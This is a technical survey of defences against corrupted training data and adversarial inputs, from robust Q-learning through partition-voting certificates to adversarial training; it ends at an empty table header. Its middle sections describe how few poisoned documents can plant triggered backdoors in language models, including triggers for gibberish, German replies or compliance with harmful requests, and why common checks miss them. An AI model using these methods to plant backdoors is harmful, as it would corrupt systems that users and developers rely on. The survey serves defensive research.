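In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps a table with one entry for each combination of a state, such as a position on a board, and an action. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. A single false reward can distort an entry, and the error can then spread because the method updates each entry using the entries for the next state.

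Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, apply Huber contamination to the rewards. Their algorithm stores past rewards for each state and action and uses their trimmed mean in place of the latest reward. It also rejects any estimate outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate. After T steps, the largest error in the table is of order 1/√T + √η, ignoring logarithms and other factors. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can avoid an error of order √η when rewards may have heavy tails.

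The user must supply η, the numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the agent must keep visiting every state-action combination. The corruption term in the upper bound on the error is larger if some combination is rare. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, removes this dependence by collecting a batch of data before each update of the table. It also allows the adversary to falsify the agent's record of which state came next. The model permits any η below one half, but the follow-up's version of the trimmed mean works only if η is below about 8%.

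### Applying the guarantees to large networks

The guarantees differ in what the user must know and what the data must satisfy.

| Method | Knowledge of the corruption | Convex loss | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEVER | η, in the version used in experiments | Needed to limit the loss, but not the gradient | Bounded variance of good gradients |
| Krum | An upper limit on the number of bad workers | Not needed | Gradient much longer than the noise |
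| Certified outlier removal | κ | Needed | Outlier tests keep the important clean data |
| Robust Q-learning | η | Not relevant | A finite table whose entries all receive visits |

Nobody knows the corrupted fraction η for text from the web or for millions of preference labels. In its regression experiments, SEVER deleted a fraction 2η of the data in total, so underestimating η leaves poisoned examples in the data, while overestimating it deletes good examples, probably starting with unusual ones.

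The assumption about variance is also doubtful. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often have a few directions with very large variance and many with little. A filter based on the largest variance may therefore pick out a genuine feature of the data. SEVER's general condition also requires the number of examples to grow at least in proportion to d/η. For a billion parameters and η = 1%, that is about 10¹¹ examples, ignoring other factors. Storing the gradients of even a million examples would take 10¹⁵ numbers.

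The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their upper bounds are invalid for non-convex losses, because an attacker could steer training towards a poor local minimum. SEVER guarantees a small gradient even without convexity, but the gradient is also small at a poor local minimum. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe SEVER as suitable for neural networks, but both of their experiments used linear models. Robust Q-learning uses a table, so the question of convexity does not arise, but a table for a language model would need an entry for every possible text.

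Large networks can also fit almost any training example, including false ones. SEVER can miss poisoned examples that the model has already fitted, as it missed some in the Enron experiment. If a network fits its whole training set, every example's gradient is close to zero at the end of training, so gradients at that point give a filter almost no information for separating good examples from bad. The defender would have to examine gradients from earlier in training or the network's internal representations of the examples, and SEVER's theorem does not cover either.

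## Backdoors planted with very few examples

The guarantees for SEVER and for certified outlier removal limit a model's average loss. An attacker can do harm while barely changing that average, by making the model fail only on inputs that contain a chosen feature. This hidden behaviour is called a *backdoor*, and the feature that sets it off is called the *trigger*.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier. They took 500 pictures of planes, gave each a grey pixel near the bottom right, labelled them as birds and added them to the 5,000 real pictures of birds. The trained network classified 90% of new planes with the grey pixel as birds. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 92.3%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

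### What a bound on average loss permits

Suppose that the loss on any input lies between 0 and 1, and that an input from the clean distribution contains the trigger with probability p. The average loss is then

(1 − p) × (average loss without the trigger) + p × (average loss with the trigger).

Total failure on the trigger inputs adds at most p to this average. A model that does well on all other inputs can therefore have a backdoor and still meet a guarantee that its average loss is below 0.01, as long as the trigger appears in fewer than 1% of inputs. SEVER's bound on the excess loss at 1% contamination is also about 0.01, ignoring constants. An attacker can make p practically zero by choosing a trigger string that almost never occurs in ordinary text. This doesn't reduce the harm, because the attacker supplies the trigger once the model is in use.

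*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) distinguishes guarantees about average accuracy, which the earlier methods give, from guarantees about individual predictions, which a defence against backdoors needs.

A bound on the parameters can sometimes extend a guarantee about average loss to inputs that contain a trigger. Suppose the true average loss has a second derivative of at least 1 in every direction, and robust training comes within 0.01 of its minimum. The parameters are then within √(2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.14 of the best ones. In a linear model, the score of an input with Euclidean norm 10 differs from the best model's score by at most 1.4, whether or not the input contains a trigger. This bound is useful if scores are usually much larger than 1.4 in magnitude. The argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex.

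### 250 documents at every model size

Language models learn from text that anyone can publish, so it matters how many documents an attacker needs. To measure this number, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. Some of the smaller models received half or twice the standard amount.

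Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

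The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which made larger models look safer because they train on more text. For the largest model, 0.1% would mean about 155,000 documents of this length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned documents in a larger training set.

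The corrupted fraction η is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so a method with an error of order √η would have an error of about 0.0013, ignoring constants. That is very small as an average error, but far larger than the probability that a phrase nobody uses will appear.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

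A backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions in a particular situation may need more examples than these results suggest, because gibberish is simple to learn. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread over the training batches. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They cite an earlier study in which gibberish backdoors did survive it, but the larger models in that study had been trained on much less text than usual for their size.

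### When clean data strengthens the poison

Extra clean data may do little to protect a model, and it can even do harm. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones.

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Each request began with the user name Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists. A model can pick up a trait from another model's unrelated output if both start from the same parameters, an effect known as *subliminal learning*. The fine-tuned copy never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 number lists to the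 training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's.

The longer training does not explain this. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists gave a rate of at most 4%. The name was essential, since removing it from all examples brought the rate to zero in all nine settings tested.

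| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples | Rate with poison alone | Clean examples added | Rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B writes as if in the 19th century | 600 | 8.1% | 20,000 | 71.9% |
| A small network reads the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 9,000 | 60.5% |

The poison in the second row consisted of obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean examples were names from the same book that are still in use. No model wrote these answers, so the effect does not depend on subliminal learning.

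In the third row, which concerns handwritten digits, the poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The clean images were also digits from 0 to 4, but without the patch and with correct labels. The poison alone made the network read patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, so in this case the clean data spread an existing backdoor to digits that the attacker had never touched. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

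### A regression account of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on the squared size of each coefficient. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let b be the part of the trait that the student model attributes to the task and t the part it attributes to the trigger, with the full trait equal to 1. Leaving out random noise, the student minimises

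n_p(1 − b − t)² + q·n_c·b² + a·b² + c·t²,

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on the clean ones, which have the task but not the trait, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely their task matches the poisoned one. The last two terms are the penalty. The task is a much stronger feature than a single name, so it needs only a small coefficient, and a is therefore much smaller than c.

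At the minimum, (a + q·n_c)b = ct. The feature with the lower cost takes the larger part of the trait, and the trigger's part is

t = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Clarke and colleagues use the constants a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the penalty for attributing the trait to the task is a thirtieth of the penalty for attributing it to the trigger, and t is only 0.03. Ordinary conversations contain no number lists, so a trait attributed to the task does not appear in them. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples makes the penalty for attributing the trait to the task very large and raises t to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data, with q = 0, leaves t at 0.03. If only 500 examples are poisoned, t reaches no more than 0.25, however many clean examples there are.

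The constants are illustrative, so the similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72% means little. Measurements of activations inside the network are better evidence. The instruction to answer in German shifts the activations of the original Qwen3-8B by 736 units. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German, but its activations shifted 100 units in the same direction for Michael and 51 for other names. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for Michael and about 30 for other names.

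The regression predicts that poison alone never works, but 50,000 poisoned lists were enough for another model, Gemma-3-4b-it. The regression also leaves out the training algorithm, though the same model never learned to answer in German when trained with plain gradient descent on small batches instead of the usual adaptive method.

A different kind of clean example has the opposite effect. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, fine-tuned models on unwanted behaviour, such as dangerous medical advice, under a prompt that asked for it. When they replaced up to half of the bad answers under that prompt with good ones, the behaviour weakened roughly in proportion to the share replaced. In the regression, such examples contain the task and the trigger but not the trait, so they lower the total that the student attributes to the two together. Because the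 examples must contain the trigger, a defender can write them only if they know what it is.

These results are consistent with the theorems on contaminated data. The theorems' upper bounds concern the worst possible poison, and adding clean data lowers η and with it the bound. A particular set of poisoned examples can still become more harmful as clean data is added, as long as the harm stays below the bound. In the digit experiment, the added images reduced η from 20% to about 4% while the backdoor spread, so diluting poisoned data with clean data does not always protect a model.

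They also undermine a common check, which is to fine-tune a model on a suspicious data set by itself and see what it does. A developer who did this with the 5,000 number lists would have found nothing wrong, and reading the lists would not have helped either. In the German experiment, the harm came from combining two data sets that were each harmless alone. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a particular template, before mixing data from several sources, but they have not tested this.

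### Filtering internal representations

Tran and colleagues' defence against their own attack applies the filter for robust means to a network's *representation* of each input, the list of numbers that the input produces in one of the later layers. The method, called spectral signatures, works as follows:

1. Train the network on all the data.
2. For each class, compute the representations of its training examples and subtract their average.
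3. Score each example as the filter does, along the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that could be poisoned.
5. Train a new network on what remains.

A trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training tends to amplify it, and the poisoned examples end up far from the clean ones in the network's later layers. The filter would not work on the images themselves because raw pixels vary too much. In the experiments, the attacker added 250 or 500 images to a class, and the filter usually removed all but a few. In the worst case reported for the main network, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of test images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Tran and colleagues also tried several filters for robust training,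 a group in which they include SEVER, and found that these did not reliably detect the poison.

They prove that the separation succeeds when the means of the clean and poisoned representations are far enough apart. Let η be the fraction of examples that are poisoned, let Δ be the distance between the two means, and suppose each group has variance at most σ² in every direction. The poison adds η(1 − η)Δ² to the variance along the line between the means. If Δ² is at least 6σ²/η, some cut-off along the direction of greatest variance misplaces less than a fraction η of each group.

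At η = 5%, the required distance is 11σ. The distance grows as the poison gets rarer, and for the 250 poisoned documents in the largest language model's training data it would be about 1,900σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter might work at smaller distances, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A more basic difficulty is that the poisoned data help shape the representation in which the filter looks for them. Bahng and Zhang point out that if an attacker's examples distort this representation, clean and poisoned examples may no longer be geometrically separate, and the filter is then not guaranteed to work. They describe defence against such attacks as an open problem. Work on easier cases includes *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code. Every attack configuration tested in that paper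 succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can detect backdoors without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures tended to label any picture containing a hat as a cat. A data set in which many cats really wore hats would have had the same effect. Some triggers exist without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball" whatever else it shows.

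The spectral signatures method relies on poisoned examples standing apart in the representation. Khaddaj and colleagues propose instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which one extra example changes the model's predictions most. They estimate this strength by training on many random subsets of the data. To illustrate the idea on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned training set, but their practical algorithm uses an approximation that needs less computation. Given the homeopathic effect, this approach has an advantage because it measures poisoned examples together with the clean data around them. However, it would still flag a strong natural feature as a backdoor.

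### Voting over separate parts of the data

Partition voting limits the effect of poisoned examples without trying to find them. Levine and Feizi divide the training set into k separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every new input. They assign each example to a part using a fixed formula that depends only on that example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Adding or deleting an example therefore affects only one part and changes at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random numbers, so that the same part always produces the same model.

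Suppose 50 models classify an image, and 34 vote for "ship", 10 for "truck" and 6 for other classes. An attacker who controls one vote can move it from "ship" to "truck", which reduces the lead of 24 by two. After 12 such moves the vote is tied at 22 each. If ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed list and "ship" comes before "truck", the answer is still "ship". This is a certificate: no set of 12 added or deleted training examples can change the prediction. If "truck" came first, the certificate would be 11. In general it is

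(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1 if the runner-up wins ties)/2, rounded down,

where the runner-up is the class that comes closest after allowing for ties. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one addition, so a certificate of 12 covers six altered examples.

The proof assumes nothing about the data distribution, the shape of the loss or how examples interact. It counts a part as lost once it contains one poisoned example, so the proof also holds when clean data strengthen the poison. The certificate applies to any input, including one with a trigger. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the remaining condition is that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data, which the tennis ball does.

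The drawbacks of this protection are that each model is trained on only 1/k of the data and that no certificate can exceed k/2. The median certificate in the table is the number of examples that can be added or deleted with the vote still correct and certified for half of the test images.

| Data set | Number of parts | Accuracy without an attack | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
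| MNIST | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 45% | none |

For comparison, Tran and colleagues' single network was about 93% accurate on CIFAR-10, and their attacks added at least 250 images. Certifying against 250 added images requires splitting the training set into at least 500 parts of about 100 images each, and accuracy had already fallen to 56% with 250 parts.

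Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the importance of rare features. Suppose a feature that identifies an unusual kind of ship appears in only 20 of the 50,000 training images. If the images are split into 50 parts, at most 20 of the models are trained on images with that feature, so the other 30 can outvote them. They can outvote a trigger that appears in 20 images in the same way. The defence therefore suppresses genuine rare features along with triggers, just as the filter deleted the few people from Turkey in the genetic data.

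If an attacker can change only labels, splitting the data into parts barely reduces accuracy. All the models can then share a representation learned from all the images without their labels, and each model uses its own part of the data only for the labels. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi obtained 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

### Voting certificates in 2026

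Later work has mostly refined the vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that there is little room for further gains. According to the conjecture, if an accurate prediction needs at least n clean examples, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of N can tolerate is at most proportional to N/n. Splitting the data into N/n parts and voting comes within a constant factor of this limit. For a fixed n, the tolerable number grows with the data set, whereas in the experiments with language models 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. Those experiments don't contradict the conjecture, because ordinary training does not use a vote.

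*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still describes partition voting as the state of the art against general poisoning. It improves on the method by dropping the assumption that a single poisoned example always changes a vote. Suppose ten models split 8 to 2 and the winner also wins ties. The attacker has to change four votes, so the ordinary certificate is 3. If each model provably needs at least 40 changed labels in its part of the data before it changes its answer, the attacker needs at least 160, and the certificate becomes 159.

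On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this extra knowledge gave a median certificate up to 26.5% larger than 1,000 parts without it. The result covers only changed labels, and the exact calculation applies to idealised networks of unlimited width. An earlier exact method for such networks handles only a few hundred training examples. For ordinary networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a method that limits how far the poison can move the parameters, but they report that its bounds can become useless after a few training steps. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the vote to graphs, where examples are linked and therefore not independent. It works as long as the part an item is assigned to does not depend on any other item that the attacker can change.

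Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to change which tool won the vote. This doesn't guarantee that the winning tool is correct. It was correct for 67% of requests, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

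Certificates for free text are much weaker, because one changed token can alter everything after it. With a vote among 20 models trained on human preferences, an average of about six tokens of an answer were guaranteed to stay the same if one training example was changed. With nine changed examples, the average was half a token or less. The vote gave more protection in practice than the certificates guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preferences with a published attack, the attack's highest success rate was 49% against a single model and 6% against the vote.

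They list triggered backdoors as an open problem. A defender can compute a certificate for a prompt that contains a trigger, as for any other prompt, but only once the prompt arrives, because the defender doesn't know the trigger beforehand.

Their certificates also cover only the fine-tuning data and hold only if the underlying model is clean. Extending them to pretraining would be far harder. A certificate against 250 poisoned documents requires at least 500 models, each trained on a separate part of the text. The largest model in the poisoning experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens. Split among 500 models, that would leave 520 million tokens each, enough for only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

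## Adversarial training against small input changes

Partition voting protects a prediction against changes to the training data, but not against changes to the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely visible change that makes one neural network misclassify an image can also make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify it. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target model. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains the model on each example after altering it with the worst change that an attack can find within the perturbation radius ε.

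### Robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest score. Let x be an input that it classifies correctly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as any permitted input z, with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, for which another class has the highest score. For an image, "permitted" means every pixel value is between 0 and 1.

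Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share for which it correctly classifies every permitted point in the perturbation ball, including the original input. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, express this through the smallest change that causes an error on each input. Suppose a classifier gets one of five images wrong without any change, and the smallest changes that cause errors on the others are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. Its clean accuracy is 80%. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, its robust accuracy is 40%.

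Researchers estimate robust accuracy with attacks, which are procedures that search for adversarial examples, because nobody can try every point in the ball around an image of 3,072 numbers. Finding an adversarial example proves that the input is not robust, but an attack can miss one that exists. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

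### How tiny changes add up

For a linear model, one can work out the worst change exactly. Let the score be w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. A change δ moves the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the largest increase comes from raising each input number by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where the weight is negative. The score then rises by

ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|w_d| = ε‖w‖₁.

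If a linear score has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, changing one input by ε = 8/255 moves the score by 0.0003. Changing every input by that amount moves it by 0.96 in the worst directions, but typically by only 0.017 in random directions, because random changes mostly cancel out. An image can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still be easy to attack.

Other norms give different limits. The score moves by at most ε‖w‖₂ under an ℓ2 radius ε, and by at most ε times the largest absolute weight under an ℓ1 radius ε. With the same weights and a radius of 0.5, the ℓ2 limit is 0.28 and the ℓ1 limit is 0.005.

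Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested the calculation on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argued that neural networks share this vulnerability because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train.

Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version usually lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. This rules out a network that is linear throughout the ball of small changes around an image, but it does not rule out small changes adding up, which only requires the slopes in successive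 regions to point in roughly similar directions.

### What adversarial training does to a linear model

In linear regression, an attacker can move the prediction w·x by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction, and the harmful direction is the one that makes the residual r larger. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use this to remove the attacker from the problem. Adversarial training minimises the average over the training examples of

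(|r| + ε‖w‖₁)² = r² + 2ε‖w‖₁|r| + ε²‖w‖₁².

The first term is ordinary squared error, and the other two penalise large weights. The result closely resembles the *Lasso*, a standard method that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the average squared error and sets many weights to exactly zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found the two methods' solutions almost indistinguishable.

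Adversarial training limits the model's sensitivity to its inputs, but it does not give bad examples less weight. An example's pull is proportional to |r| + ε‖w‖₁, so it keeps growing with the residual r, as under least squares, whereas Huber's loss caps it. In the earlier regression with a true slope of 1 and one output changed to 1,000, adversarial training with ε = 0.1 gives a slope of 51.8, compared with 55.4 for least squares and 1.07 for Huber's loss. With the extreme input added instead, adversarial training and least squares both give 0.005.

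A model with more parameters than examples may even reproduce the bad data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for independent training inputs and any ε up to a threshold, adversarial training is solved by the smallest weights that fit every training output exactly, including any false ones.

In classification, the penalty from adversarial training can shrink to almost nothing. With labels y of 1 and −1, the margin of an example is y(w·x + b), and the attack lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is only 0.00005 if the margin is still 10 after the attack. Sensitivity to the attack then adds almost nothing to the loss, whereas a penalty added directly to the loss does not shrink as the margin grows. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but a direct ℓ1 penalty on the first layer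 was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025.

### From one gradient step to many

For a neural network there is no such formula, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which way to move each number. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

z = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

With a perturbation size of ε = 0.25, the fast gradient sign attack raised a network's error on handwritten digits to 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, and the error under attack fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error under attack at 86.2%. Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so it does not always make a network less accurate on clean data.

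Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the single step with several smaller ones. Their goal was the min-max problem of preparing for the worst, with a separate limit on each input:

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)],

where y is the correct label. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for the inner maximum. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, their training loop worked as follows:

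1. Move each image in the batch to a random point in its ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and change every number by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a number is now more than 8/255 from its original value, move it back to that limit.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. Update the parameters using the gradient of the loss at the attacked images.

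Step 5 relies on Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but in the experiments the loss under attack still fell steadily. With seven attack steps, each update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

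| Test of the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% on clean images, about eight points higher than with adversarial training. Larger networks reached a lower loss under attack, while some small ones assigned every image to the same class.

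Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The attacks ended at widely separated points but reached similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and that a network trained against PGD would withstand all such attacks. The experiment cannot rule out rare points with much higher loss that gradient-based attacks fail to find.

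### Defences that only blocked the search

Many other defences of the time seemed strong because they were tested against weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. No real defence can achieve this, because an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, which prevented PGD from finding adversarial examples that still existed.

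Athalye and colleagues found a way around each form of the problem. Some defences first pass the image through a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding its pixel values. Since the step hardly changes the image, the attacker can run it as normal but ignore it when computing the gradient. Other defences change the image at random, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random changes. A third kind first runs a long optimisation on the image, which makes the gradient vanish or explode, so the attacker searches only among images that the optimisation would leave unchanged.

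These attacks reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, stayed 55% accurate. Mądry and colleagues' network stayed 47% accurate, close to what they had reported.

A gradient can also vanish by accident. In a two-class classifier, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1/(1 + e^L), where L is the correct class's lead in score. For a lead of 5, this factor is 0.007. Multiplying all scores by 10 changes no prediction, but it raises the lead to 50 and shrinks the factor to 2 × 10⁻²², which a computer typically rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where the gradient was zero for almost every input number. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work.

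Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one, and cautioned that the list might be incomplete. But other researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the absence of these signs is not enough to show that a defence is sound.

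The problem persists in adversarial training that saves computation by using one attack step instead of several. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with a one-step attack and tested it after every pass through the data. Between one pass and the next, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. The one-step attack still failed to fool the network, and robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack was as high as 86%. The training loss was also a poor indicator of the collapse. When Pan moved the parameters gradually from their running average to their values after a collapse, the loss changed by no more than 7.5% while robust accuracy fell by about 70%. The network stayed robust with the averaged parameters, so for a related training method, Pan proposes resetting the parameters to the average whenever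 robustness on held-out images drops.

### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody would have to tune an attack for each new defence. It combines four methods:

- A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress slows, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- The same search with a different loss, which divides the correct class's lead by the gap between high-ranking scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant therefore has no effect.
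- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 changes per image.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two classifiers, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

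The leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard then covered more than 120 models and also listed the best known accuracy figure for each, because specialised attacks sometimes find errors that AutoAttack misses.

Scionis and colleagues measured how much AutoAttack misses. They ran a large pool of attacks on each model, recorded the smallest harmful change any attack found for each image, and scored AutoAttack by how close it came to this combined result across the range of radii. On 13 models, it scored between 98.3% and 99.7% for ℓ∞ changes and between 93.7% and almost 100% for ℓ2 changes. The leaderboard's ℓ∞ figures are therefore probably close to what the best known attacks would give, though an unknown attack could lower them.

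Their other objection is that the leaderboard tests each model at a single radius. A model that leads at 8/255 can fall behind at a larger radius if its accuracy drops faster. When Scionis and colleagues increased the ℓ2 radius beyond the standard value, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. A small lead at the standard radius is therefore weak evidence that a model is more robust in general.

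### The accuracy of robust models in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the version of ImageNet used here has 1,000. The last two columns show the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

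| Data set and radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Most robust model (clean, robust) | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
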